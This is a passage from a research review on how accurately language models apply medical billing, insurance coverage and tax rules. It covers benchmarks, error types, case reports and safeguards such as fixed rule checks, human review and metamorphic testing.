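The worked claim depended on two exceptions, and other tests suggest that exceptions are especially hard for language models. *RuleWeaver* (2026) describes scenarios in which a model has to find and apply the five relevant rules out of 200. The models scored consistently low on rules that depended on an exception and much higher on superficial instructions, such as citing rules in the right format.

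Under Medicare's transfer policy, home care soon after discharge reduces the hospital's payment unless the care is unrelated to the stay. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on chains of conditions like this, including some under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 decided 61 of those 68 cases correctly and rejected the other seven, which qualified.

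The researchers then ran each of the seven failed cases ten more times, and the model was wrong all 70 times, so taking the majority answer from several runs would not have helped. They also tried a prompt that told the model to consider each exception separately. This reduced the wrong refusals from seven to four but produced 20 false acceptances, so the share of right answers fell from 90 to 65 percent. A payer using this prompt would avoid a few wrong denials but pay many claims it should have denied.

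In April, the researchers repeated the test, and most of the failures had disappeared. The model was now wrong on about 1.5 percent of the spacecraft cases, although it had the same name and its developer had announced no new version. Simpson and colleagues argue that a model's accuracy can change without notice. They have a commercial interest in that conclusion because they work for Aethis, a company that develops software for applying rules. The improvement weakens their other argument, that language models are unsuited to such chains. But if a payer had measured its tool's accuracy in March, the figure would have been out of date by April, and the next change might make the tool less accurate.

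### Newer models on tax returns

Researchers have tested newer models on US income tax returns, which resemble payment rules in that many lines depend on the results of earlier lines. The standard test, *TaxCalcBench* (2025), contains the taxpayer's information and the correct result for each of 51 returns. In July 2025, the best model calculated fewer than a third of the returns correctly.

Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, used the test returns with rules for tax year 2025 and much stronger models.

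| Model | Lines right | Whole returns right | Lines right, with web search | Whole returns right, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 83.2% | 38% | 88.6% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.6% | 40% | 89.0% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5% | 40% | 84.4% | 48% |

As with the insurance claims, whole cases were right far less often than single answers. Mistakes on tax forms also cluster, because one wrong figure for income makes many later lines wrong. Web search raised GPT-6's score by only 5 points on single lines but by 28 points on whole returns, so correcting a small number of lines made many returns correct. The gain also suggests that part of the problem was missing or outdated information about the rules, which is easier to fix than poor reasoning.

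Han and colleagues found that the errors of GPT-5.5, an older model, were concentrated in the tax forms' longer chains of dependent calculations, the longest of which had 30 steps. GPT-6 did far better when it wrote a program from the forms and used that program to do the calculations. The program got 95 percent of returns right at the first attempt.

*TaxLab*, from DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, is closer to office work. Its 55 invented taxpayers leave out some necessary facts at the start, so the model has to identify what is missing and request it from a simulated taxpayer. Among nine models, Claude Fable 5.1 most often reached the right final result, on 81.8 percent of returns. Claude Opus 5.5 most often got every key line right, on 64.0 percent. Fable 5.1 therefore got every key line right on at most 64.0 percent of returns, so at least 17.8 percent of its returns had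 the right final result but a wrong key line.

Opus 5.5's mistakes were also unevenly spread. Its error rate on the deduction for medical and dental expenses was more than five times its average. That deduction depends on a taxpayer's spending, not billing codes, but a payer could face the same problem if a model with a good average score did poorly on a service that the payer often covers.

Letting a model look up rules and run calculations does not always help. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks on tax, airline baggage fees, immigration and housing law. On difficult baggage-fee cases, which require a model to apply a price list with many conditions, OpenAI's o3 was right 38 percent of the time when it answered directly and 91 percent when it saw worked examples and wrote a short program for each case. On difficult tax sums, the same change lowered its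 score from 34 to 15 percent.

*DAR*, a follow-up by Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), put the rules in a file that models could search and let them run code. On the difficult tax calculations, accuracy rose from 30 to 60 percent for GPT-5.2 and from 36 to 54 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But it fell from 34 to 11 percent for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, and on baggage fees every open model dropped to almost zero. The researchers chose these tasks for their difficulty and switched off extended reasoning in the GPT models, so accuracy should be higher on ordinary cases. They also counted any case that took more than ten minutes as wrong, which may account for part of the open models' decline. Even so, a clinic that runs a small open model on its own computers to keep patient records private could make its payment calculations less accurate by adding the tools that help a larger model.

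## Are written answers from language models about billing and coverage rules correct?

People also ask language models to explain payment rules. A biller might ask whether Medicare covers an injection, an insurer's clerk might ask what a policy excludes, and a patient might ask for a letter disputing a bill. They act on the answer, often without reading the rule itself.

Few researchers have tested language models' written answers about billing or coverage rules, and there is less evidence on American rules than on Australian ones. In the closest test, 28 models got about 65 percent of Australian billing questions right without looking anything up, and the best of them got at least 92 percent right.

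### Five kinds of wrong answer

Suppose a biller asks whether Medicare will pay for the woman's office visit as well as her knee injection. Medicare will pay for both if the visit was separate work and the claim has modifier 25. A model could get this wrong in at least five ways.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Invented rule | "Yes, if the visit lasted at least 30 minutes." Medicare has no such condition. |
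| Outdated version | "Yes, if the note has a detailed history and examination." These helped to set the visit level until 2021. |
| Wrong payer's rule | "Yes, but the payer may automatically cut the visit by one level." That is Cigna's policy. |
| Missed exception | "No, the price of the injection includes the visit." This is the general rule, but separate work is an exception. |
| Source that does not support the answer | "Yes", with a reference to a real Medicare manual chapter about something else. |

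Giving the model the current rule will usually correct an outdated answer, but it won't help if the model misses an exception in that rule.

Each state has its own income limits for Medicaid, which decide whether the program will pay for a person's care at all. In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for the limits for pregnant women, infants and parents in the 50 states and the District of Columbia, putting each of the 153 questions to both models twice. The models were right 48 to 68 percent of the time about pregnant women and infants, but only 21 to 28 percent of the time about parents. Some limits for parents are set in dollars, so they change every year when expressed as a percentage of the poverty line.

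The next table counts the questions on which a model gave the same wrong number both times.

| What the wrong number matched | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier limit in the same state | 22 | 16 |
| Another state's current limit | 10 | 25 |
| A common federal figure | 8 | 6 |
| None of these | 11 | 15 |
| Total | 51 | 62 |

When asked about infants in New Mexico, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol gave New York's income limit, 405 percent of the poverty line. The numbers in the "none of these" row may be made up, but some could be real limits from before 2018, because Feng did not check limits from that period.

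Even a full list of real limits doesn't always show why an answer is wrong. Claude's answer for parents in Oklahoma was 41 percent, which is Iowa's current limit but was also Oklahoma's limit in 2018. Feng counted such answers as outdated. Counting every match with another state as a wrong-state answer would have raised the total from 10 to 37 for Claude and from 25 to 47 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Feng ran both models at their lowest reasoning settings and without web search, so the scores are a poor guide to how accurately a chatbot would answer if it could look up the limits.

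### Questions about Australian billing

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 language models on 142 questions about Australian health rules. Fifty-two of the questions concerned billing under Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. They covered which services a doctor may bill, how the length of a visit affects the billing code, and which codes a doctor may not claim together. A program scored the answers by exact match. The models could decline to answer.

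On average, the 28 models got 64.8 percent of the billing questions right. That average includes small and older models, so a biller who uses one of the best should get better answers. GPT-6 Astra Pro had the highest overall score, 92.7 percent, and scored at least 92.3 percent on billing. Most models rarely declined to answer, so most of their failures were confident wrong answers. Across all subjects, the share of confident wrong answers ranged from 6.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra Pro to 47.8 percent for Llama 4 Maverick.

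Epstein then asked each question again and included the clause that settled it. In the comparison, models had failed 791 times without the clause, and with it they answered correctly in 684 of those cases. Every model scored at least 90 percent with the clause. However, Epstein had written each answer from that same clause, and for 37 questions the clause contained part of the answer word for word. A billing tool has to find the right clause first, and it may find an old one or one for a different service.

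Epstein looked for the source of some wrong answers that ten of the models gave in July. Of the 153 that could be classified, 66 percent came from an outdated Australian rule, 22 percent from another country's rule and 12 percent from no rule. Another 418 wrong answers could not be classified. The percentages cover all the subjects, not just billing.

Missed exceptions were harder to fix. One question, which may not have been about billing, depended on a clause containing the words "unless there are exceptional circumstances". Even when given that clause, 13 of the 28 models still answered that no exception applied.

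The answer key is the test's main weakness. Epstein, a general practitioner, wrote it alone, and no independent expert has reviewed it. Its answer to a question on preventing rheumatic fever came from guidance replaced in 2020. Nineteen models gave the current answer and were marked wrong until Epstein corrected the key. But on a billing question, eight of nine models agreed with each other and contradicted the official source. A biller who checks one chatbot's answer by asking another may therefore get the same wrong answer.

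Australian doctors bill these services under one national schedule. An American biller also has to know which insurer's policy applies, so a model has more chances to use the wrong insurer's rule.

### American coverage questions and the missing facts

In an American test described in *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (2026), GPT-4.1 read insurers' own coverage documents for seven plans and judged the same 814 procedure codes under each. It agreed with human decisions 82 percent of the time overall, and between 77 and 88 percent of the time for individual plans. A program that always gave the most common answer might have done about as well, because the accuracy and F1 scores reported for the systems in the test are consistent with each other only if most codes, probably four-fifths or more, had the same correct answer.

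Other American tests are older. Langston, Charness and Boot (2023), in *CHATGPT, WHAT IS A DEDUCTIBLE?*, compared four digital assistants with people on Medicare and found that Google Assistant's answers about the programme were significantly less accurate than theirs. The Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI* reports mixed results from web-based chatbots on questions about Medicaid and food aid in seven states. The chatbots often risked giving wrong information in a confident tone.

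Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) is a larger and more recent test, but it covers only SNAP, the federal programme that helps people on low incomes buy food. Policy experts checked 459 scenarios for the test. SNAP rules depend on facts about a household, such as its income and who lives there, and involve no procedure codes or contracts between insurers and hospitals. But like Medicaid, SNAP combines federal and state rules, and Congress has recently changed it.

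In June, Vals AI published results for 230 of the scenarios under four conditions.

| | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| One reply only | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Follow-up questions allowed | 52.7% | 58.4% |

These are averages across the models. Web search helped much less than in Australia, where it raised the scores of all ten models Epstein tested with it to between 84 and 95 percent. This is probably because Epstein's questions already contained the relevant facts, while people who ask about SNAP often leave some out, so a model can find the right rule without being able to determine whether the person meets it.

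Patients' questions about coverage usually resemble the SNAP questions. Someone who asks whether insurance will pay for a scan may not mention the plan, the diagnosis or the treatments already tried. A model that answers without asking for these facts has to assume them, so it may quote a rule correctly but apply it to the wrong situation.

By October, Claude Opus 5 had the best score with both aids, 76.9 percent. The models did worst where local offices follow their own unpublished procedures, where rules had recently changed, and where several rules interacted. Insurance questions can involve all three.

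### Why predicting an appeal is not reading the policy

*Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (Gartner, 2025) presents a collection of texts and a test for assessing whether a patient's appeal of a denied claim is likely to succeed. The collection contains 8,311 documents with 419 million words, including federal and state law, agency guidance, Medicare and Medicaid coverage rules, medical guidelines and summaries of past appeals. Labels on each document let a search tool limit its results to New York Medicaid, for example, and exclude Ohio law. Gartner acknowledges that the collection lacks commercial insurance contracts and the latest versions of some laws.

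The test uses external appeals, in which an independent reviewer decides whether the insurer was right to deny coverage. A model reads a short description of the denial and predicts whether the reviewer will overturn or uphold it, or answers that the description is insufficient. The descriptions come from about 74,000 past cases in New York and California. The case summaries often reveal the result, so Gartner went through 1,000 of them by hand and marked the facts a patient would have known before appealing. A small model trained on those examples then extracted these facts from the rest.

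After seeing two examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini correctly predicted whether reviewers had upheld an insurance denial 53.2 percent of the time on 9,745 test cases. Reviewers had upheld 53.1 percent of the denials, so always predicting "upheld" would have done about as well. Three much smaller models that Gartner trained on past cases scored between 71 and 74 percent.

The small models could only learn which kinds of appeal tend to succeed, because the descriptions contain neither the patient's policy nor the medical chart. Their higher scores therefore do not mean that they understood coverage rules better. In California, for example, reviewers overturned more than 80 percent of appealed denials of Harvoni, a hepatitis C drug, under state-regulated commercial plans. A program that predicted success for every such appeal would usually be right without reading any policy, but it would be wrong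 about every patient whose denial was upheld.

Past decisions can also be mistaken or biased, so Gartner warns against treating the predictions as "appropriate, rather than expected, outcomes". A patient who is told "you will probably lose" may conclude that the insurer is right and give up on treatment that the policy covers.

### Letters that persuade but contain errors

Doctors can use language models to write letters asking an insurer to approve a treatment in advance. Awan and Raza (2026), in *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write letters for 45 invented patients. Each model's letters averaged more than 97 percent of the available points for criteria such as accurate diagnoses, past treatments and medical argument.

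The administrative details were much weaker. None of GPT-4o's letters included a billing code for the treatment, and about half of the other two models' letters lacked one. Only Claude's letters included requests for approval for a specific period, in 12 of 45 cases. The prompt had no instruction to include these details, but many insurers need the codes to process a request.

The researchers also withheld each insurer's conditions to see whether the models knew them. One patient had arthritis in both knees and a Medicare Advantage plan that would pay for hyaluronic acid injections only after steroid injections and physiotherapy had failed. All three letters mentioned the relevant history, but none said that it met the plan's condition. Awan and Raza report no invented clinical facts in any of the 135 letters, though they checked only five in full detail.

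In *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology*, Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5 write 29 letters requesting kidney drugs and supply the diagnosis codes. The codes were right in 23 letters. Most of the mistakes involved the stage of chronic kidney disease. In several letters, the model used the code for stage 3b when the patient's test results indicated stage 3a, which is less severe.

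Reviewers rated the reasoning as strong in 26 of the 29 letters, so at least three of the six letters with wrong codes received that rating. A doctor who skims a draft for its medical argument could easily sign a letter with a wrong code.

Two letters cited research that did not support the request. One requested Velphoro, which lowers phosphate in the blood, but cited a real trial of an anaemia drug. The other cited data from trials of a different drug from the one requested. Such references are harder to catch than invented ones because a search will find the trials.

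Tests of medical references in general have found far higher error rates. *Med-V1* (2026) tested how well GPT-4o and GPT-5 supported medical claims when they had to cite papers by their identification numbers in PubMed, an index of medical papers. The numbers led to real papers, but the cited paper did not even partly support the claim in 96.3 percent of cases for GPT-4o and 85.7 percent for GPT-5. Both models did better when they could write out a full reference.

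Language models also still make up papers. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, researchers checked 300 references that GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 generated on the intensive care of brain conditions. They found errors in 55 percent of the references, and 28.3 percent matched no existing publication. The kidney letters probably did better because each needed only one source, and the guidelines and trials for those drugs are well known. An appeal for an unusual treatment may depend on more obscure papers, which someone should read before sending the letter.

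### The $195,000 hospital bill

In late 2025, news outlets widely reported that a family had used Claude to cut a hospital bill from $195,628 to about $33,000. Briefly's *I used Claude to negotiate $163,000 off a family member's hospital bill* summarises an essay that one of the family wrote for Business Insider. The writer's 62-year-old brother-in-law had a heart attack in June 2025 and died after four hours of treatment at a hospital in Ventura, California. He had let his health insurance lapse while he looked for a cheaper plan.

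Moneywise's *New York man lost brother-in-law to a heart attack* identifies the relative as Matt Rosenberg. He asked for an itemised bill and used Claude to compare it with Medicare's rules. According to Free Press Journal's *How This Family Reduces Hospital Bill By Over 83% Using AI Chatbot*, Claude found that the hospital had charged for a main procedure and also for its component parts. The duplication may have added around $100,000. Rosenberg then used Claude to help draft a letter to the hospital threatening legal action and bad publicity.

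The story rests on Rosenberg's own account. Free Press Journal describes it as unverified, and Dan Weissmann, a reporter on health costs, had not checked it when he wrote about it in *I'm getting (cautiously) AI-curious* (2025). Reports also differ on the final bill, which Moneywise gives as $37,000.

Even if every detail is true, the lower bill does not show that Claude read the rules correctly. Medicare refuses to pay separately for many component procedures, so Claude may well have been right about that. But the patient was not on Medicare, and Medicare's coding edits limit what it pays a hospital, not what the hospital may charge someone without insurance. If Claude told Rosenberg that the charges broke rules that applied to this bill, it made the wrong-payer error. Medicare's price could still be a sensible basis for negotiation, because it shows what the hospital accepts for other patients.

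A different rule might have justified a similar reduction. California limits what hospitals can collect from some uninsured patients with low or middle incomes to roughly what a public programme would pay. If the family qualified, they could have been entitled to a much lower bill even if the hospital had not charged twice for anything.

The hospital may also have settled to avoid a lawsuit or bad publicity, or because it doubted that it could collect the full amount from a dead man's family. Hospitals made similar reductions before these chatbots existed. Drew Calver, a Texan who had a heart attack, owed about $109,000 after his insurance paid. MPR News' *The amazing, disappearing hospital bill* (2018) reports that the bill fell to $782 within about a day of the first national news story about it. It later fell to $332, according to KFF Health News, which had investigated the case.

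To find out whether Claude was right about the Ventura bill, an independent coder would have to compare the itemised charges with the medical record and the rules for uninsured patients. Without that check, the case is good evidence that a chatbot can help someone understand a bill and negotiate, but weak evidence about the chatbot's accuracy.

Companies such as Claimable now sell AI-assisted insurance appeals. A high success rate would help patients whatever the cause, but Gartner notes that some reviewers pay little attention to the letter, so an appeal can succeed even if the letter contains a mistake. Weissmann also warns that the federal law protecting the privacy of medical records applies to healthcare providers but not to companies like OpenAI.

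### Official sources make mistakes too

Help lines, often the alternative to a chatbot, can also be unreliable. In 2004, GAO made 420 test calls to Medicare's help line for patients and received an accurate answer 61 percent of the time. That year it also tested the lines that answered doctors' billing questions, and only 4 percent of 300 answers were both correct and complete, though an incomplete answer can still be useful. These results are more than 20 years old, and they cannot be compared directly with the models' scores because the questions were different.

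More recent evidence is limited to individual examples. In RACmonitor's *Not Just AI will Hallucinate Answers*, Ronald Hirsch, a physician who advises hospitals, describes slides from a Medicare contractor that listed "inpatient" and "observation" as the only two options for a hospital patient. Observation is a service for outpatients, and the slides left out the correct status for someone having outpatient surgery.

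Hirsch found a more serious mistake on a CMS website. Under the Two-Midnight Rule, Medicare generally pays inpatient rates for a hospital stay if the doctor expects the patient to need hospital care over at least two midnights. Medicare Advantage plans have had to follow this standard since 2024. But CMS's question portal gave Hirsch a ready-made answer that plans did not have to follow the rule for hospitals under contract with them. The answer cited a passage in a Medicare manual about how plans process claims, which is a different matter.

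A hospital that believed this answer might not challenge a plan that refused to pay for an inpatient stay. A chatbot that searched for official guidance could make the same mistake and cite a real CMS page that supported the wrong answer.

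## Which safeguards make automated rule application more reliable?

A biller can check a chatbot's answer before sending a claim, but software that handles thousands of claims a day needs most of its checks built in.

The main design for more reliable rule application divides the work between ordinary software and a language model. The software applies every rule that depends only on codes, dates, quantities and prices, and the model answers narrow questions about the clinical note. For the woman's knee injection, the software would find the rules in force on the date of her visit, check for barred pairs of codes and calculate the price. The model would judge only whether the note documents that the doctor guided the needle with ultrasound and kept a recording. If it judged correctly, the overcharge described in the second section would not happen.

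One safeguard is to have a language model interpret the notes and a fixed program apply the payment rules. The program can't interpret a note, but it won't skip a quantity limit or apply last year's price by accident, as a language model might. Restricting a model to valid codes, as CPTCoder does, is a simpler safeguard, but the model can still choose the wrong valid code.

### How the decision-basis contract works

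Hölter, Geis and colleagues (2026) set out a detailed version of this design in September, in *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*. The "contract" is not a legal agreement. It is a fixed set of rules about which part of the system decides what, and what happens when a part fails. The system compares a doctor's claim with a fee catalogue and the note in five steps:

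1. The program finds the version of the catalogue in force on the date of treatment. If it finds none, or more than one, it stops without consulting the model.
2. It checks that each code exists in that version, that the total quantity claimed for each code is within the limit, and that no two codes exclude each other.
3. For each item with a known code, the model receives the note, the quantity, and the code's description with a list of facts the note must contain. It has to choose one of three answers: the note supports the item, contradicts it, or lacks a required fact.
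4. If the model answers that the note supports or contradicts the item, it must quote the note. The program discards the answer if it can't find those exact words there.
5. The program derives the result from the recorded findings. A broken rule or a contradiction means that the claim is not supported. Failing that, an unknown code or a discarded answer means that the system can't evaluate the claim, and a missing fact means that the documentation is insufficient. The program approves the claim only if every item passes every check.

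In one test case, the note records that the doctor injected a drug into a muscle and did not take blood, but the claim includes a blood sample. The claim passes the rule checks because its codes and quantities are allowed. The model should flag the contradiction and quote the relevant sentence from the note, and the program then marks the claim as not supported.

Engineers call a system like this fail-closed because it withholds approval when something goes wrong. That protects the payer, but a claim the system doesn't approve may still be valid. If an insurer automatically denied every claim the system couldn't evaluate, a doctor could lose money because a model left out a quotation.

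### Fewer false approvals, but not more correct decisions

Hölter and colleagues tested the contract on 36 invented cases, using a 14-code catalogue modelled on the German fee schedule. Nine of the claims deserved approval. Four open models, all small enough to run on a hospital's own computers, handled each case both with and without the contract. Without it, the model received the whole case and catalogue in a single request and decided everything itself.

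| Model | Correct results with the contract | Correct results with a single request | False acceptances with the contract | False acceptances with a single request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma4:31b | 28 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| medgemma:27b | 22 | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| qwen3:14b | 33 | 32 | 0 | 2 |
| qwen3:4b | 28 | 32 | 1 | 0 |

The contract helped medgemma:27b most, cutting its false acceptances from 14 to 5 of the 27 claims it should have stopped. But gemma4:31b made no false acceptances with or without the contract, so the contract only reduced its correct results, from 35 to 28. Across all four models, false acceptances fell from 16 to 6, but correct results also fell, from 118 to 111 out of 144.

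The quotation check caused some of the loss. In the main test and a variant of it, the check discarded 21 answers, 19 of which were right. In one case, gemma4:31b correctly found that the note ruled out an examination on the claim, but it supplied no quotation, so the system reported that it couldn't evaluate the claim. The check is also easy to pass, because the program only confirms that the quoted words appear in the note, so an irrelevant quotation or even a single letter would be accepted.

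The lists of required facts were more clearly useful. For 14 items in the cases, the note lacked necessary information, such as how long an infusion lasted. The four models recognised the gap in 44 of 56 attempts with the lists and in 29 without them. This fits the result from Leipzig, where written coding rules helped GPT-5 more than the official catalogue did.

Having a program derive the result also prevents the decision from contradicting the model's own findings. One claim included the code I1, which is not in the catalogue (the code for a blood sample is I01). Working alone, qwen3:14b found that no rule covered I1 but still approved the whole claim. Under the contract, a program given the same finding does not approve the claim.

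These results are weak evidence about performance on real claims. Claude Fable 5 drafted the cases, two of the researchers settled the correct answers, and each model ran only once. The notes are a few sentences long, and the two versions of the catalogue have only 28 entries combined, so a model can read all of them in one request. It could not do that with Medicare's 4.5 million correct-coding edits, so fixed rule checks may be more valuable there, although someone still has to build a correct catalogue first.

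### Turning a policy into rules once

Many coverage policies exist only as prose, which a fixed program can't apply. *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (January 2026) describes a system in which a language model translates each policy into rules and an ordinary program then runs them.

The system first has to find the passages that decide coverage, and other passages often sound more relevant. A search for an insulin pump, for example, may return text about diabetes education when the coverage rule is in a section on medical equipment. About 20 certified coders marked the deciding passages in 172 plan documents, and the researchers used their choices to train a search model.

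GPT-4.1 then lists yes-or-no properties of each procedure code, such as whether it is surgery or involves an implant. It does this once per code, and once per plan it turns the retrieved passages into rules about those properties. In one published example, a plan covers a procedure as virtual care if it is telemedicine, takes place live, uses both sound and video, and reaches the patient at home and outside a medical facility. After that, the program can look up any code without a language model, and a reviewer can see which rule it used.

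| Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 reads the whole plan document | 82% | 0.89 |
| Rules from the retrieved passages | 87% | 0.93 |
| GPT-4.1 reads the retrieved passages | 92% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5-mini or o3 reads the retrieved passages | 94% | 0.96 |

The rules did better than GPT-4.1 reading the whole document, but GPT-4.1 did better still when it read the retrieved passages directly. The search step therefore seems to explain the improvement, and translating the passages into rules lost some accuracy. All the scores should be read with caution because most of the codes apparently had the same correct answer.

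The rules' main attractions are that people can inspect them and that they are cheap to run. The researchers report a 44 percent saving, which matches the difference between $2,702 for the rules, including training the search model, and $4,840 for GPT-5-mini to process 11,000 codes. But the GPT-5-mini figure looks far too high. It works out at 44 cents per code, enough to buy about 1.8 million input tokens at the price the researchers give. The search step passes on at most ten passages of around 1,500 tokens each, which would cost less than half a cent. Unless GPT-5-mini wrote extremely long answers, the real saving was probably much smaller, if there was one.

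The system also has a narrow task. It works from the description of a procedure and has no information about the patient, so it can find that a plan covers knee injections but can't determine whether a particular patient has already tried physiotherapy. A human reviewer makes the coverage decision. One of the researchers works at Optum, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, and the test used internal data that outsiders can't check.

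### Why a mistranslated rule is worse than a misread one

A language model that rereads a policy for each claim may misread it for some patients and not others, whereas a rule it has mistranslated into code gives the same wrong answer every time. Suppose a plan excludes cosmetic surgery but covers breast reconstruction after cancer. If the model leaves out the exception when it writes the rule, the program will run as designed but report that the plan doesn't cover reconstruction for any member.

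This kind of omission was the system's most common fault. In 73.5 percent of the wrong results, a rule applied but had the wrong logic, often because the model had missed a relevant property in a long list. In the other 26.5 percent, no rule applied. Those cases are easier to handle because the software can send any code without a matching rule to a person, while a result from a faulty rule looks like any other.

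An expert who finds a mistake in a coded rule can correct it once and fix the answer for every later patient, so it makes sense to review the translation of policy into code most carefully. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, which reports experiments with American benefits policy, found that models translated policy into code better when the prompts were detailed and the logic was simple. It also concludes that people must review the results. Payment rules with nested exceptions would need the closest review.

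### Do human reviewers make coding better?

Both systems rely on a person to handle what the software can't, and most coding tools leave the final choice to a coder. *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2025) reports a crossover trial that tested how much such a tool helps. Fifteen Swedish and Norwegian participants, most with more than five years of coding experience, each coded ten long hospital notes and then ten short ones. One group had the tool for the long notes and the other for the short ones. For each note, the tool suggested five to seven diagnosis codes, which the coder could accept or ignore.

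| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Median time, long notes | 270 seconds | 121.5 seconds |
| Median time, short notes | 101.5 seconds | 119 seconds |
| Accuracy, long notes | 62% | 67% |
| Accuracy, short notes | 60% | 70% |

The researchers estimate that coders saved 123 seconds, or 46 percent, on the long notes. Neither the time difference on the short notes nor the gains in accuracy were statistically significant. With so few coders, the trial could easily have missed a real improvement. It also covered only codes for digestive diseases, and one senior coder decided which answers were correct.

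The make-up of the groups may also have distorted the times, because the notes were in Swedish and some coders were Norwegian. On the long notes, five of the six coders with the tool were Swedish, while six of the nine without it were Norwegian. The groups then swapped, so most of the coders with the tool on the short notes were Norwegian. If Norwegians read Swedish notes more slowly, this would exaggerate the time saved on long notes and could hide a saving on short ones. This remains possible because the researchers assigned people to groups alternately instead of randomly and compared different people's times on each set of notes.

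*Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System*, an earlier study from Taiwan, found the reverse pattern. Eight coders raised their median F1 score from 0.832 to 0.922 with a tool but saved no time. The weakest coder's score rose from 0.652 to 0.892, while the strongest coder's fell from 0.980 to 0.951. A hospital whose coders are already very accurate might therefore gain little from such a tool, although one coder's small drop could be due to chance.

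### When people trust the software too much or too little

People who check a program's suggestions tend to accept them even when other information contradicts them, which is called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms graded correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced readers, so experience reduced the errors but did not prevent them.

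*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer parallel to payment rules. In the study, 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for SNAP food benefits and other programmes, each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules. A control group had no help. The others saw a suggested answer with each question, which they believed came from a chatbot, and the researchers controlled how many of the suggestions were right.

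| Share of suggestions that were right | Caseworkers' average score |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Good suggestions raised caseworkers' scores by 27 percentage points, a much larger gain than in the coding trial. But a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds on the questions they found easiest without help.

Caseworkers also rejected good advice. Those whose suggestions were all correct still got only 65 percent of the hardest questions right, compared with 22 percent for those without help. Once the suggestions were more than about 80 percent accurate, caseworkers did worse than if they had accepted them all. Adding a human reviewer to an accurate tool can therefore make the final answers less accurate.

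The researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, so reviewers who can consult the policy might be better at telling good suggestions from bad. This is a reason to show reviewers the relevant rule and a quotation from the note, as the decision-basis contract could do. Hölter and colleagues have not yet tested whether that helps. Reviewers also need enough time to read what they are shown, which Cigna's medical directors did not have when they signed off denials in batches.

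A payer or hospital can measure the problem by mixing claims with known errors into reviewers' normal work and counting how many they catch. This is sensible quality control, but the experiments above did not test whether it makes reviewers more careful.

### Tests before release

Because reviewers miss errors, the software needs thorough testing before it handles real claims. Four kinds of testing are suitable for payment rules, and Medicare's rule for patients who leave hospital early illustrates what each could find.

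| Test | Example | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Known cases on both sides of an exception | Two patients get home care after discharge, one for the condition treated in hospital and one for something unrelated | The program reduces both payments, or neither |
| Cases on either side of a date limit | Home care begins three days after discharge, then four | The check counts two days instead of three |
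| Altered-fact pairs | The same stay lasts five days, then six | The program forgets to pay double for the first day |
| Old and new software run on the same past claims | Last month's claims go through both versions | An update stops a check from recognising the DRG |

Testing with altered-fact pairs has the best supporting evidence. Computer scientists call the method metamorphic testing, and its advantage is that the tester only needs to know how the amount should change, not the right amount itself. Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022) used it in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* to check OpenTaxSolver, a free program for US tax returns. They wrote 16 rules about pairs of taxpayers who differ in specified facts and automatically generated tens of thousands of pairs.

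The tests found faults in the program. For 2020, married people who filed separate returns could not claim a tax credit for low earners, but the program failed to apply this condition. It had passed the same tests for 2018 and 2019, so passing the tests under one year's rules did not guarantee that it would pass under the next year's. For 2021 the law changed to allow such claims, which made the program's behaviour correct even though no one had fixed it.

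A test that compares a pair of claims can miss a fault if it checks only the direction of the change in payment. The stay in the second section had a full payment of $12,000 and a daily rate of $2,000. A program that fails to double the first day's payment would pay $10,000 for five days and $12,000 for six, so it would pass a test that a longer stay never pays less. The correct payment reaches the $12,000 limit on the fifth day, so a test that the payment is the same for six days as for five would catch the mistake.

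Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues (2025) automated tests like this in *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*. Language models wrote programs from official tax documents, and another model looked for places where the tax changed at the wrong rate, failed to jump at a threshold or kept changing after it should have levelled off. The system used those failures to repair the code. In the hardest task, on retirement payments, the share of checks passed by the worst of ten programs rose from 45 to 69 percent with GPT-4o-mini, from 72 to 88 percent with GPT-4o and from 78 to 93 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

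Simpler tests that checked only direction raised the same scores to 55, 83 and 86 percent, so the more detailed tests added some accuracy. The detailed tests also used about four times as many tokens as writing the code without tests. The models date from 2024, and the researchers wrote the reference program themselves, but the comparison is direct evidence that this kind of testing makes translated rules more accurate. The rules still aren't reliable enough to use unchecked, since even the best of the three models produced a program that failed 7 percent of the checks.

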